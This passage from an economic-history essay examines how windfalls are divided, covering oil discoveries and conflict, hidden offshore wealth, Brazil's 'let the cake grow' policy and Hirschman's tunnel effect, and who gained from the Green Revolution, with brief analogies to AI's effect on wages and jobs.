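Almost all of this increase seems to come from countries with recent political violence. Where there had been an armed conflict in the previous decade, a discovery raised the chance of conflict by 11–18 percentage points, from a base of 37–39%. Where there had been a coup, the chance rose by 11–14 points, from a base of about 20%. In countries with neither, Lei and Michaels found no significant effect. They did not separate countries with a rule for sharing oil money from those without one, so the difference between peaceful and violent countries could be due to a settled division of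 the money, good institutions or several other things.

The same study gives only weak evidence about the total. Income per person and government spending may have risen by about 6% in the decade after a discovery, but this result does not hold in every version of the analysis, and private consumption did not clearly change. On average, then, countries did not become poorer after finding oil, but they gained surprisingly little from a large increase in production.

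Studies of prices give more mixed results. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin 2020) combined 46 natural experiments and found that changes in commodity prices have no effect on conflict on average. However, higher prices for crops that need many workers tend to reduce conflict, while higher oil prices tend to increase it. In Lei and Michaels's model, a crop boom raises wages, so people give up more income by fighting, while an oil boom mostly increases the wealth to be won. Transformative AI could increase that wealth and lower wages at the same time, and both changes would make conflict more likely.

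Whether rebels can reach the wealth may also matter. *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation* notes that Qatar, Norway and Gabon went forty years without a civil conflict despite their oil, and that Angola and Azerbaijan ended wars as their oil wealth grew. The study finds that price rises worsen conflict in countries whose oil is on land, where armed groups can steal it, and reduce conflict where the oil is offshore. Offshore money goes to the government, which can buy more weapons. Peace of that kind is weak evidence that the losers accept the division.

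### Where the money goes

Even without violence, a windfall can disappear before it reaches most people. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2009) compares Brazilian municipalities that have more and less oil. The state-controlled oil company Petrobras pays royalties under national law, so municipalities do not have to fight over their shares. Municipalities with oil took in more revenue and reported spending more on many kinds of public services. But in household surveys and other records, services, infrastructure, social transfers and family incomes improved much less than the reported spending implied, if at all.

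To find out why, Caselli and Michaels searched news reports and federal police records. Allegations of illegal activity linked to mayors were more common where oil output was very large. These allegations fit the gap between the accounts and the surveys, although they do not prove theft and reporters may look harder at rich towns. Most of the money seems to have been wasted or stolen without shrinking the total, since offshore oil had no measurable effect on the rest of the local economy. Dividing the money between governments by a fixed formula did not ensure that mayors used it to benefit residents.

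*Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth* (Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues, 2017) measures how much oil money goes into secret accounts abroad. It uses restricted data on deposits that residents of about 200 countries held between 1977 and 2010 in 17 places known for bank secrecy, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands. When the oil price doubles, deposits from oil-rich autocracies rise by 22%, an increase worth nearly 1.5% of those countries' GDP. The same price rise adds about 10% to GDP, so roughly 15% of the windfall ends up in hidden accounts. The paper finds no such effect in oil-rich countries with stronger checks on their rulers, which fits the view that good institutions must come first.

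Andersen and colleagues can't identify the depositors from their data, but they think politicians are more likely than oil companies or ordinary savers, partly because deposits from autocracies begin to rise a few quarters before elections, when rulers have more reason to worry about losing power. They cite Abacha as a typical case. He embezzled $2–4 billion and hid it in at least twelve jurisdictions. The estimate leaves out money held through shell companies in the havens themselves, so the true figure could be higher.

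These accounts are what Lane and Tornell mean by a hiding place with lower returns. But 15% is much less than the whole windfall, and the voracity effect requires groups to take more than all of it. Some of what they take will never appear in a bank account because they spend it on useless projects or jobs for supporters. Still, the study supports the simpler claim that unchecked rulers steal part of a windfall, which a single ruler can do without rivals.

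Armand, Coutts and colleagues (2020), in *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?*, tested a possible remedy in northern Mozambique, where companies had found a huge gas field but had not yet begun to sell the gas. They randomly assigned communities to different treatments. In some communities, only the local leader was told about the discovery and the money it might bring. In others, residents were told too, and some of them also met to discuss how the community should use the money. A control group received no information. IDP's *What explains the low development in countries with natural resources?* puts the sample at 2,065 heads of household.

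Leaders did more to capture the benefits for themselves where only they received the information, but where citizens received it and took part in the discussions, people became more active in local affairs and violence fell. Armand and colleagues measured this with surveys, records of conflict and experimental games in which leaders handled real money. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than any comparison between countries. 3ie (2019), which funds such evaluations, concluded that information campaigns should reach citizens as well as their leaders.

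The experiment also shows that the contest can begin before the money arrives. If parties put off the division until they know how much there is, the best-informed people may use the delay to try to secure a larger share. Information is a limited remedy, however. An Islamist insurgency began in the same province in 2017 and by 2021 had forced TotalEnergies to suspend a $20 billion gas project. The insurgency's causes go well beyond gas, and village meetings were unlikely to stop it.

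### Whether there is a resource curse

Researchers use the term "resource curse" for different claims about growth, war and democracy, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute the claim that oil hinders democracy. Earlier studies mostly compared oil-rich countries with others over a few decades, so what looked like an effect of oil could easily have come from some other lasting difference, such as a long history of autocracy. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy. They judged that only eight of 53 resource-reliant countries might have suffered from a resource curse.

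In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period before the 1970s. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. They did so about five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only larger producers as oil countries.

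They also object that Haber and Menaldo counted a country as unharmed by oil if it became more democratic over time. Most of the world became more democratic in those years, and oil states did so more slowly than the rest. The criticism seems fair, because oil may well have slowed a country's move toward democracy without stopping it.

Andersen and Ross's result complicates the lesson from Norway, where an early public claim to the oil worked well. Oil seems to have become a threat to democracy when states, rather than foreign companies, began to receive the money. Giving a government a large stake in AI could therefore help citizens share in the gains but also make their rulers less dependent on them. That risk is greatest where voters can't already remove the government.

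The claim that resources reduce growth bears most directly on whether the total shrinks, and it has the weakest support. Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov's *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (2015) reviewed 402 estimates from 33 studies. About 40% of papers found that resources reduce growth, another 40% found no effect, and 20% found that they increase it. After adjusting for differences in method and for journals' preference for striking results, the review found only weak support for a resource curse. *The Paradox of Plenty*, a review of 1,419 estimates from 69 studies, found a mild curse, and only in developing countries.

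Research from 2026 has not settled the matter. Gylfason and Zoega, in *Catch-Up and the Curse of Oil*, argue that some studies miss the curse because they leave out how rich each country was at the start. Poor countries tend to grow faster than rich ones, and ignoring this can hide the harm from badly managed resources. Arezki and Rota-Graziosi (2026), in *Power fragmentation and the resource curse*, find something closer to the voracity effect inside governments. A finance minister wants tax revenue, while a mining minister wants to offer tax breaks to attract investors. When the mining minister shares the national leader's home area or ethnic group, the government gives up more revenue through these breaks and collects less tax overall.

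Guyana, which began producing oil in late 2019, is a newer test. It has two large ethnic blocs, and whoever wins an election controls nearly everything, so the conditions for a destructive contest seem to be in place. Yet in *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find little evidence that oil has made a coup or civil conflict more likely. They see serious threats to Guyana's democracy, but trace them to the electoral system and politicians' weak commitment to democratic rules, both of which predate the oil.

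## How long people wait for their share: Brazil's growth-first policy

Even if the total grows and nobody fights over it, people may lose patience before their share arrives. *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) is the best-known account of how this happens. Albert Hirschman, a development economist, wrote the main text, and Michael Rothschild added a mathematical appendix.

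Hirschman imagines a driver caught in a traffic jam in the left lane of a tunnel, where both lanes go the same way. When the cars in the right lane start to move, the driver cheers up, taking this as a sign that the jam has cleared. If only the right lane keeps moving, the drivers on the left suspect foul play, and some eventually cross the double line. People in a growing economy react the same way when a neighbour finds a better job. They know little about their own future income, so they treat the neighbour's success as a clue to it. This reaction, called the tunnel effect, depends on self-interest rather than generosity.

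Hirschman's best evidence comes from Brazil. In a February 1961 survey of people in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro, nearly half said their situation had got worse over the previous five years, and another three in ten said it was much the same. Yet most also said the growth of industry had benefited people like themselves. When they explained how, they talked almost entirely about jobs that friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found.

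### How patience runs out

In Rothschild's model, group B's income grows at a steady rate *g* while group A's stays the same. A expects its own future income to be somewhere between the two, but gives B's income less weight each year that nothing arrives. If this weight fades at a rate *h*, and *k* measures how much A envies B, then after *t* years A's wellbeing has changed by

(*e*^(−*ht*) − *k*) × *g* × *t*.

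The table uses made-up rates, with B's income growing by 10% a year and A's hope fading by 10% a year.

| Years of waiting | Change in A's wellbeing, no envy | Change with some envy (*k* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| 10 | +0.37 | +0.17 |
| 15 | +0.33 | +0.03 |
| 20 | +0.27 | −0.13 |
| 30 | +0.15 | −0.45 |

Without envy, A's wellbeing peaks after ten years. With some envy, it peaks after about six, and after sixteen A feels worse off than at the start, although its income has never fallen. Doubling B's growth rate doubles every number in the table but doesn't change when the turning points come, so in this model faster growth makes people happier while they wait, but they don't wait any longer.

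Hirschman thinks the passage of time alone can bring on the turning point. Another theory of the period held that revolutions follow a sudden downturn after long improvement. He agrees that a downturn makes trouble more likely, but doesn't think one is necessary. Rulers may therefore get no warning, and the easy early years make them complacent. A government that has put off dividing the gains can't tell from the present calm how much time it has left.

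The effect is also weak or absent in some societies, because people have to believe that their turn could come. If one ethnic, religious or regional group gets most of the gains, the others are likely to conclude almost from the start that it is exploiting them. For this reason, Hirschman thought Nigeria and Pakistan should never have tried to grow first and distribute later. Something similar happens when foreigners take most of the new opportunities. People also have more hope of getting their turn if they put others' success down to luck rather than favouritism. Hirschman expected tolerance of inequality to fall as a few large companies came to dominate an economy. AI looks unpromising on several of these counts, especially in countries that own none of the leading companies.

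Hirschman concluded that a country with a strong tunnel effect can pursue growth first and equality later, while a country without one has to pursue both at once. A country may not find out which kind it is until it has started pursuing growth. Durongkaveroj (2018) reviews the research that followed and still considers Hirschman's idea valuable for understanding how tolerance changes among people whom growth leaves behind.

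### Who said the cake had to grow first

Brazil's armed forces overthrew President João Goulart in 1964 and governed until 1985. Brazilians often sum up the regime's economic policy as "let the cake grow before sharing it", and usually attribute the line to Antonio Delfim Netto, finance minister from 1967 to 1974. The Brazilian news site Congresso em Foco repeated the attribution when he died in 2024.

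Delfim denied having used the slogan. Andrada and Boianovsky (2019), in *Economic Debates under Authoritarian Regimes*, found no archival record of him using it, and he told them in 2018 that it was "stupid". But he and other policymakers did defend the idea behind it. In 1973 he said that a poor country could not distribute income it did not have, and that the basic problem was to grow and then distribute from a larger output. Mário Henrique Simonsen, who succeeded him as finance minister, wrote in 1972 that it was no use sharing poverty before creating wealth. Roberto Campos, the planning minister until 1967, argued that a poor country short of savings should accept a high concentration of income.

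Ministers did not say when the cake would be divided or how big it had to be first. They had not asked the public, either. When the magazine *Veja* asked Delfim how he knew that Brazilians preferred growth to redistribution, he replied that anyone could find out through personal contacts.

By then it was dangerous to disagree openly. In December 1968 the government issued Institutional Act No. 5, which suspended habeas corpus and tightened censorship. Congresso em Foco's *Delfim Netto, o último protagonista da ditadura militar* quotes Delfim Netto at the meeting that approved it. He fully supported the act but thought it did not go far enough. He wanted the president to be able to change the constitution so that Brazil could develop faster.

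### What the censuses showed

Brazil's economy grew by 11.1% a year between 1968 and 1973, up from 4.2% in the four years before, according to Veloso, Villela and Giambiagi (2008) in *Determinantes do “Milagre” Econômico Brasileiro (1968-1973)*. After six years it was almost 90% larger. They attribute much of the acceleration to the delayed effects of the regime's reforms between 1964 and 1967, particularly the tax and banking reforms.

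The 1970 census let economists compare incomes with those of 1960. Among people with some income, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it, rose from 0.50 to 0.57. This means that the average income gap between two randomly chosen people in this group rose from about equal to the average income in 1960 to about 1.14 times the 1970 average.

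Barone, Bastos and Mattos (2015), in *A distribuição de renda durante o “milagre econômico” brasileiro*, reproduce the figures behind this change.

| Earners | Share of income, 1960 | Share of income, 1970 | Rise in average real income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 40% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 18% |
| Next 20% | 13.8% | 10.8% | 8% |
| Next 30% | 35.0% | 31.4% | 23% |
| Richest 10% | 39.7% | 47.8% | 67% |

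On these figures, every group gained, and the people in the middle gained least. Other economists who used the same census thought the poorest half might have lost a little. In *Income Distribution in Post-1964 Brazil*, Fox re-examined the question using a newly released sample of the 1970 census, and noted that scholars disagreed about both the causes and the extent of the rise in inequality. It is still unclear whether poverty fell in the 1960s. In the city of São Paulo, infant mortality rose every year from 1965 to 1973, which suggests that conditions for some of the poorest families were getting worse, not just failing to improve.

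General Emílio Médici, then president, admitted in 1970 that "the economy may be doing well, but most people are still doing poorly". World Bank president Robert McNamara embarrassed the government much more in April 1972, when he singled out Brazil in a speech as a country whose growth had barely helped its poor. McNamara later recalled that Delfim came to Washington three times to object. Delfim first said the figures were wrong, then blamed education, and on the third visit conceded that the income distribution was skewed and that education was not the only reason.

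### Policy or scarce education

McNamara's figures came from Albert Fishlow, a Berkeley economist who had led a group of American advisers in Brazil. Fishlow published his results in May 1972 and mainly blamed policy for the rise in inequality. The regime had held down the minimum wage and suppressed unions, and he thought the outcome reflected its priorities, including "destruction of the urban proletariat as a political threat".

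Wages set through collective bargaining fell behind prices too, because of a formula the government imposed. In *A Critical Review of the Relation between the Post-1964 Wage Policy*, Macedo (1977) explains that each year's rise was supposed to restore the average real wage of the previous two years, then add half of the inflation the government expected in the coming year, plus an allowance for productivity. Until 1968 the government kept forecasting too little inflation. If it forecast 10% and prices then rose by 25%, workers received 5% for future inflation instead of the 12.5% an accurate forecast would have given them. They could do little because the government had banned almost all strikes.

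The Finance Ministry answered Fishlow by commissioning a study from Carlos Langoni, a young economist with a doctorate from Chicago. It gave him detailed census data that other researchers could not get. Langoni argued that inequality rose because rapid growth had raised the demand for educated workers faster than schools and universities could supply them, so employers bid up the pay of the few who had degrees. He expected inequality to fall once more people had finished school. In his statistical model, education, age, sex, region and sector accounted for 59% of the variation in incomes in 1970, and education mattered most.

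Fishlow had already written in his 1972 article that it was "a long leap of faith" to assume that schooling alone directly affected inequality. Langoni's critics added that family income influences how long people stay in school. The government also decided how many schools to build, so it was partly responsible for a shortage of educated workers. Langoni pointed out in turn that the real minimum wage had been falling since 1961, three years before the coup.

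The timing of the rise in inequality counts against Langoni's explanation. If the boom had caused the rise by making skilled workers scarce, inequality should have risen mostly after 1968. But the British economist John Wells found, from yearly data on pay in industry and services, that the largest rise came in 1965 and 1966, under the new wage policy. *A history of inequality*, which uses tax records to follow top incomes from 1926 to 2015, similarly finds that the richest 1% raised their share of income from 18% to 26% between the coup and the early 1970s, and that most of the increase came before growth resumed in 1968. Besides restraining wages, the regime had cut income tax and given tax incentives to the very rich.

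But Macedo gives a good reason not to attribute all of the rise in inequality to the minimum wage. The minimum wage protected only workers with formal jobs, and a survey found that 28% of Brazilians with a money income earned less than half of it. A higher minimum would have done little for them directly, and some formal workers might have lost their jobs. This limited coverage may help explain why people in the middle gained less than the poorest in the 1960s. Fishlow seems to have been right that policy raised inequality, but the minimum wage was probably only part of that policy.

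### Modern farms without land reform

The regime had also promised to redistribute land. In November 1964, a few months after the coup, it passed a Land Statute that allowed the state to expropriate large, badly used estates and distribute the land. According to Barone and colleagues, Campos, then planning minister, later described the statute as part of a grand design to widen access to land, and said the design was "unfortunately frustrated".

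The government expropriated very little land and modernized the large farms without breaking them up. From 1965, a national credit system offered farmers loans at interest rates often below inflation, which amounted to a subsidy. Banks wanted land as security, so the largest subsidies went to those who already owned the most land. The number of tractors rose from about 61,000 in 1960 to 545,000 in 1980.

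Landowners needed fewer permanent workers as a result. A 1963 law had also given rural workers many of the rights of urban ones, and many owners avoided the cost by evicting the families who lived on their estates and hiring labourers by the day. The share of Brazilians living in the countryside fell from about 55% in 1960 to about 32% in 1980. After a drought in the Northeast in 1970, the government planned to settle 100,000 families along a new road through the Amazon, but it settled fewer than a tenth of them. The plan did not require landowners elsewhere to give anything up.

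Some farm workers did gain from growth. Macedo reports that a typical day labourer in the state of São Paulo earned 59% of the minimum wage in São Paulo city in 1964 and 134% of it in 1974. The minimum wage was losing value during those years, but the labourer's pay more than doubled relative to it, probably because factories and building sites were competing for workers. However, São Paulo was the country's richest state, and higher wages gave these labourers no claim to the land. Unlike the smallholders in many accounts of Asia's Green Revolution, they had no harvest of their own to sell.

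### Patience or fear

Brazil was fairly quiet during the boom, and Médici was popular. The tunnel effect and police repression could each have kept the country quiet. Andrada and Boianovsky attribute Médici's popularity to both growth and censorship. The government removed 79 federal deputies from office in 1969, and in 1972 it destroyed a newspaper supplement because it contained articles critical of income distribution. Academic economists could still argue about Gini coefficients, partly because the regime regarded them as technicians and partly because ministers could not silence the World Bank and thought their own case was stronger.

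The favela survey is better evidence of patience because it took place three years before the coup. By 1973, Hirschman listed Brazil among the countries where the tunnel effect had worked for a while and then ended in disaster. He expected that when the effect faded, governments would first restrict political participation and suppress protest. On this reading, Brazilians' patience had largely run out before the boom, and the regime relied on force instead.

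People's actions when they had a little more freedom support this. In the congressional elections of November 1974, the opposition could campaign on television and won 16 of the 22 contested Senate seats. The economy was still growing by about 8% that year, though inflation had roughly doubled. In 1977 Brazilians learned that official figures had understated inflation in 1973, and the metalworkers' union in the suburbs of São Paulo calculated that employers owed its members a further 34.1%. To the workers, this looked much like cheating. Strikes began there in May 1978 and spread across the country over the next two years.

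These events show that a government can avoid dividing the gains for years without anyone's consent, as long as people cannot punish it. We can't tell from them how patient Brazilians would have been in a democracy.

### When the division came

The regime itself was the first to drop the doctrine. Its 1974 development plan rejected the "theory of waiting for the pie's growth" and called for redistribution while the economy grew. The real minimum wage began to recover, and the richest 1% briefly lost a little of their share. But by the 1980 census the Gini coefficient had risen again, from 0.56 to 0.59. These figures use a slightly different measure from the one above.

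During the boom years, Brazil could have given the poor a larger share of growth at little expense to everyone else. The poorest 40% of earners had about 10% of income in 1970. In 1973, when the economy grew by 14%, giving them a fifth of that year's growth would have raised their incomes by 28%, and everyone else's would still have risen by about 12%. Campos would have objected that the rich saved their money and that their savings paid for the growth. At a conference in Rio that August, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal disagreed, pointing out that Sweden had built its welfare state without waiting to become rich.

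Brazil missed that chance. In the 1980s it had heavy foreign debts, little growth and runaway inflation. The rich could protect themselves from inflation much better than the poor could. When democracy returned in 1985, people demanded their share of an economy that had almost stopped growing.

The 1988 constitution met some of those demands. Rural workers had previously received a pension of half the minimum wage from the age of 65, usually only one per household. The constitution raised it to a full minimum wage, lowered the age to 60 for men and 55 for women, and gave wives a pension of their own. Rural unions had campaigned for these changes, and the elected assembly that wrote the constitution adopted them. Payments at the new rate began in the early 1990s, and the number of rural pensions rose from about 4 million to more than 6 million within a few years. A farm worker who was 33 when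 the regime passed its Land Statute would have been about 60 when the new payments began.

Inequality between households began a long decline only in about 2001. The Gini coefficient for household income per person then fell from about 0.59 to 0.52 by 2014. Governments raised the minimum wage by roughly 70% in real terms and paid grants to poor families through the Bolsa Família programme. More schooling also reduced the extra pay that educated workers earned, much as Langoni had predicted, though some thirty years after his book. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had led the metalworkers' strikes, was president for most of this period.

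The successors of the people who had promised to share the cake were the ones who shared it, after strikes and elections had given poorer Brazilians some power. People waited 24 years for the constitution and about 37 for a lasting fall in inequality.

Even then, the richest gave up very little. *A history of inequality* finds that their share of income has hardly changed since the late 1990s. Household surveys show the Gini coefficient for adults' incomes falling by 7% between 2006 and 2013, but they miss much of what the richest earn. Correcting for this reduces the fall to between 3% and 5%. Governments paid for the larger welfare state mostly through taxes on goods and services, which poor people pay too. Brazil started taxing large dividends again only in 2026, after exempting them for thirty years.

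Land ownership has changed least of all. The 1988 constitution protects productive farms from expropriation, a protection landowners fought hard to include. Later governments settled hundreds of thousands of families, often on remote public land. The Gini coefficient for farm sizes rose from about 0.84 in 1970 to about 0.87 in the 2017 agricultural census.

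## Who gained from higher farm yields: the Green Revolution and land reform

Like Brazil, which barely used its Land Statute, much of Asia modernized its farming while leaving most land with the same owners. In the Green Revolution, which began there in the mid-1960s, farmers planted new varieties of wheat and rice that yield far more than the old ones if they get enough fertilizer and water. It affected hundreds of millions of people who owned little or no land, so it is a large test of raising output first and settling distribution later.

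### How a larger harvest divides

The extra grain goes first to whoever owns the land or has a right to part of the crop. Labourers gain if the new methods need more labour, because farmers then hire more people or raise wages. People who buy food gain if the larger harvest lowers prices.

Suppose a landlord and a tenant split the crop from one hectare equally. The old seeds yield 1,000 kg of grain, so each gets 500 kg. New seeds double the yield, but the seed, fertilizer and water cost the equivalent of 300 kg of grain, and the two split this cost equally. Each is left with 850 kg after costs, so the tenant's income has risen by 70%.

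The landlord could evict the tenant and hire labourers instead. With the old seeds, wages and supervision might cost 600 kg and leave the landlord 400 kg, so keeping the tenant is better for the landlord. The new seeds need more weeding and care, which might raise the cost to 900 kg and leave 800 kg, still slightly less than the landlord's 850 kg from sharing. But a tractor, a driver and a few harvest workers might cost 600 kg whatever the yield. That would leave only 400 kg at the old yield but 1,100 kg at the new one, so the landlord would gain by evicting the tenant once yields rose.

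| | Landlord | Tenant family |
|---|---|---|
| Old seeds, equal shares | 500 kg | 500 kg |
| New seeds, equal shares, secure tenure | 850 kg | 850 kg |
| New seeds, tractor, tenant evicted | 1,100 kg | 200 kg |
| New seeds, family owns the land | 0 kg | 1,700 kg |

The third row assumes that the evicted family earns 200 kg of the 600 kg in harvest wages. It then has less than half of what it had before the yield doubled, but more time to look for other work. A landlord's promise to keep the tenant on would not help much, because the commitment problem applies here too.

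Limiting rents can make eviction more likely. If a law cuts the landlord's share to 37.5% of the harvest, a landlord who keeps the tenant and still pays half the costs is left with 600 kg. The landlord's gain from evicting the tenant then rises from 250 kg to 500 kg, so a rent limit needs to come with protection against eviction.

If many farmers adopt the new seeds and the price of grain falls by a quarter, the secure tenant's 850 kg is worth as much as about 638 kg was before, still more than the original 500 kg. A labourer with the same cash wage can buy a third more grain. A farmer whose fields are too dry for the new varieties harvests the same amount as before but earns a quarter less for it.

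### The early warnings

Well before the new seeds arrived, people worried that landlords would take the gains. A 1951 United Nations report, quoted in *Significance of Land Reform*, described a landlord class that secured "the major part of any increase in agricultural yields".

Wolf Ladejinsky, an American agricultural economist who had helped design Japan's land reform, toured India's new wheat and rice areas in the late 1960s. In 1969 he reported that sharecroppers were "if anything, worse off now than before". He wrote that improved land had become so valuable that owners did not want tenants to acquire rights in it, and "their preference is to be rid of them". Osmani (1993), in *Growth and Entitlements*, quotes this passage as typical of the early criticism. Ladejinsky (1970) presented the warning to American foreign-policy readers in *Ironies of India's green revolution*.

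In *India's Green Revolution*, Frankel (1971) studied five districts, from Ludhiana in Punjab to Palghat in Kerala. She argued that faster growth had worsened inequality and social tension, and might eventually destroy political stability in the countryside.

In Thanjavur, one of Frankel's districts in the far south, high-caste landlords had already massacred a group of Dalit farm workers, members of the lowest castes, after a campaign for higher wages that followed bumper rice crops. *Asian Drama Revisited* links this massacre and the Maoist rising at Naxalbari in West Bengal to the new farm strategy, on the grounds that such violence broke out in the areas that had gained most from it. The link is convincing for Thanjavur, where labourers were demanding part of a larger harvest, but weaker for Naxalbari, where the rising began in spring 1967, less than a year after the government launched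 its programme for the new seeds.

*Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?* (Freebairn 1995) examined just over 300 studies published between 1970 and 1989. About four in five of those that reached a conclusion on inequality found that it had widened.

But the findings varied a great deal with the author and the type of study. Western authors, and essays and studies covering several countries, usually found wider inequality. Asian authors, and case studies of particular places in India and the Philippines, were more likely to find no such effect. Counting studies also gives an essay based on other people's work as much weight as a long-running survey of the same villages.

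Inequality can also widen without anyone becoming poorer. If a large farmer's income triples while a small farmer's doubles, the gap grows but both are better off. Osmani complains that critics often treated evidence of a widening gap as evidence that the poor were becoming poorer.

### What later surveys found

Some of the best evidence on what happened to the poor comes from North Arcot, a district in Tamil Nadu. Researchers from the universities of Madras and Cambridge studied eleven villages there in the early 1970s, and another team returned about ten years later. It was a hard place for the poor to get ahead, with output of only about $95 per person in 1980/81, according to Ramasamy, Hazell and Aiyasamy's *North Arcot and the Green Revolution*.

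Hazell and Ramasamy, in *The Green Revolution reconsidered*, found that small farmers and landless labourers gained proportionally as much as large farmers. Small farmers were slower to plant the new varieties, but nearly all eventually did. A chapter on labour in the book describes earlier research in the district that found villages with better irrigation could farm for more of the year and had more demand for labour and, "contrary to some expectations", higher wages.

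This explains some of the disagreement with Ladejinsky and Frankel, who visited while large farmers were still ahead. But comparing two dates can't separate the effect of the seeds from other changes in between, such as new jobs in nearby towns. Evidence over a longer period is also limited. *The Green Revolution and Poverty in Northern Tamil Nadu* (2020) covers five rounds of village studies up to 2014, but the fifth round included only one of the original eleven villages.

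Osmani asks why the early fears mostly did not come true in South Asia, starting with the prediction that rich farmers would use their profits to buy out poor ones. Most poor families sold land only in an emergency, when they needed a fixed amount of cash. A family that needs 10,000 rupees has to sell an acre if land sells for 10,000 rupees an acre, but only half an acre if the Green Revolution doubles that price. In fourteen villages in Punjab, the amount of land sold rose by 7.9% a year before the new seeds came and fell by 1.1% a year afterwards.

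Small farmers could also use the new seeds on tiny plots, because they didn't need a large farm to spread the cost. Many lacked the money for fertilizer at first, but governments expanded credit and subsidized fertilizer and irrigation. Some large farmers borrowed cheaply from banks and lent the money to small farmers at higher rates. Osmani thinks this helped small farmers adopt the seeds, though critics called it exploitation.

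The argument about tenants is similar to the one about hired labour above. The new varieties need more careful work, such as weeding, which a labourer on a fixed wage has little reason to do well. A tenant who keeps part of the crop has more reason, so without tractors the new varieties should make tenants more useful to landlords. In a Bangladeshi survey of the main season for the new rice, 35% of farmers growing it rented land, compared with 16% of those growing traditional rice. Tenants did lose land in Punjab and neighbouring Haryana, but mostly before the new seeds arrived, when landlords took land back because they feared new laws protecting tenants.

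Labourers gained from the extra work. In Bangladesh, replacing traditional rice with the new varieties raised the labour needed per acre by 40–50%. Demand for hired labour rose even more, because farm families were already fully occupied during the busiest weeks. Real farm wages rose in several parts of India between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s and did not fall anywhere, although more people were looking for work. Even in the heavily mechanized northern states, where farmers used less labour per hectare, total farm work increased because irrigation let them plant more crops a year.

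### The effect on whole countries

*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates what would have happened to countries without the new seeds, which village studies cannot show. It relies on two differences: scientists developed improved varieties of different crops at different times, and some countries could grow those crops better than others. It finds that the new varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, it estimates, income per person in the developing world in 2010 would have been 17% lower and the population 223 million larger. An earlier version of the study, covering 84 countries, found that adopting the new varieties reduced both births and deaths.

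These averages don't show who received the income, but they do show how much would have been lost by withholding the seeds until every country had settled its land disputes. The Green Revolution is a much better example than Brazil for supporters of growth first, because many poor people gained without waiting for government transfers.

The losers may also have lived outside the villages that researchers studied most. Mantell reports on a broad assessment, begun by an international network of agricultural research centres, that found the Green Revolution lowered food prices and improved diets. Some farmers whose yields had not risen lost income because they had to sell at those lower prices. A survey of villages that adopted the seeds leaves out both these farmers and the people in cities who gained from cheaper food.

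Who gained also depended on the type of technology. Cline (1973), in *Interrelationships Between Agricultural Strategy and Rural Income Distribution*, judged that improved seeds and fertilizer had the greatest immediate effect on production, that mechanization was most likely to concentrate rural income, and that land redistribution was most likely to increase both output and equality. AI that does a person's whole job is closer to tractors, which could replace labour, than to improved seeds, which made labour more valuable. The gains of South Asian labourers are therefore not a good guide to what would happen to people whose jobs AI takes over.

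### Chilalo: higher yields without a tenancy law

In the Chilalo district of Ethiopia, a development project supplied seeds and landlords bought tractors. About 400,000 people lived there in the 1960s, most in families that grew barley and wheat for their own use. Roughly half the farmers were tenants, and many paid their rent as a share of the crop.

Sweden's aid agency paid for most of the Chilalo Agricultural Development Unit (CADU), which began work in September 1967. *An Experiment in Ethiopia* (Bruno 2017) describes how the Swedish planners avoided large machines to raise yields without putting people out of work. They tested wheat from Ethiopia, Kenya and Mexico on local soil, and the best varieties yielded up to twice as much as the local wheat when grown with fertilizer. CADU also bought the harvest at a fair price and lent farmers seed and fertilizer at very low interest. By 1971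 it had enrolled a quarter of the people it was meant to help.

Incomes rose across the population, but large farmers' incomes rose much faster. Large farmers could more easily risk trying something new, while sharecroppers had less reason to grow more because the landlord took part of any increase. CADU then refused credit to farmers with more than a certain amount of land. This brought in many more small farmers, but local officials and landowners still steered much of the benefit to themselves. CADU also tried to organize peasant cooperatives, but local elites resisted so strongly that the cooperatives had little effect before the revolution.

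The evictions happened partly because landowners copied the mechanized farm that CADU ran at Kulumsa to produce seed. CADU's planners had not foreseen this, though they had set up a system of model farmers for peasants to copy. The landowners saw from Kulumsa how profitable modern farming could be, and the Ethiopian government was subsidizing those who mechanized. In the example above, a subsidy worth 200 kg would make eviction profitable even at the old yield. By 1970 landlords had evicted a large number of tenants, and in August CADU's director, Paulos Abraham, wrote to Sweden that the project itself "seems to have contributed to the process". CADU hired some of the evicted tenants and tried to promote local industry, but the evictions continued.

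A tenancy law could have protected these families. The planners had known that tenancy was a problem and had looked for a district with better conditions, but they gave it only a few lines in their reports. They cited Gunnar Myrdal on the importance of agriculture but left out his insistence on land and tenancy reform. Swedish diplomats later pressed Ethiopia for a law, and Robert McNamara praised their efforts when he visited in 1970. The government drafted a bill, but landowners were powerful in parliament and it never passed. Ensene concludes that CADU achieved two of its four aims and failed at the others because the government did not keep its side of the agreement, especially on land reform.

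Sweden could threaten to stop paying, but stopping would have hurt the small farmers more than the landlords, who already knew how to grow the new wheat and could buy their own tractors. In the Chad case, the World Bank could freeze an account, but Sweden had nothing similar to withhold from the people breaking the bargain.

After 1970, Ethiopians took over most senior posts at CADU, and many of them opposed the old order. Students in Addis Ababa were demonstrating for "land to the tiller". Henock Kile, who succeeded Paulos, helped draft plans for land reform while running the project, and a coalition of landlords fought to stop him in the last months of the empire. The army removed Emperor Haile Selassie in September 1974. The evictions had added to rural anger, but army mutinies, fuel prices and a famine the government had tried to hide probably did more to bring him down.

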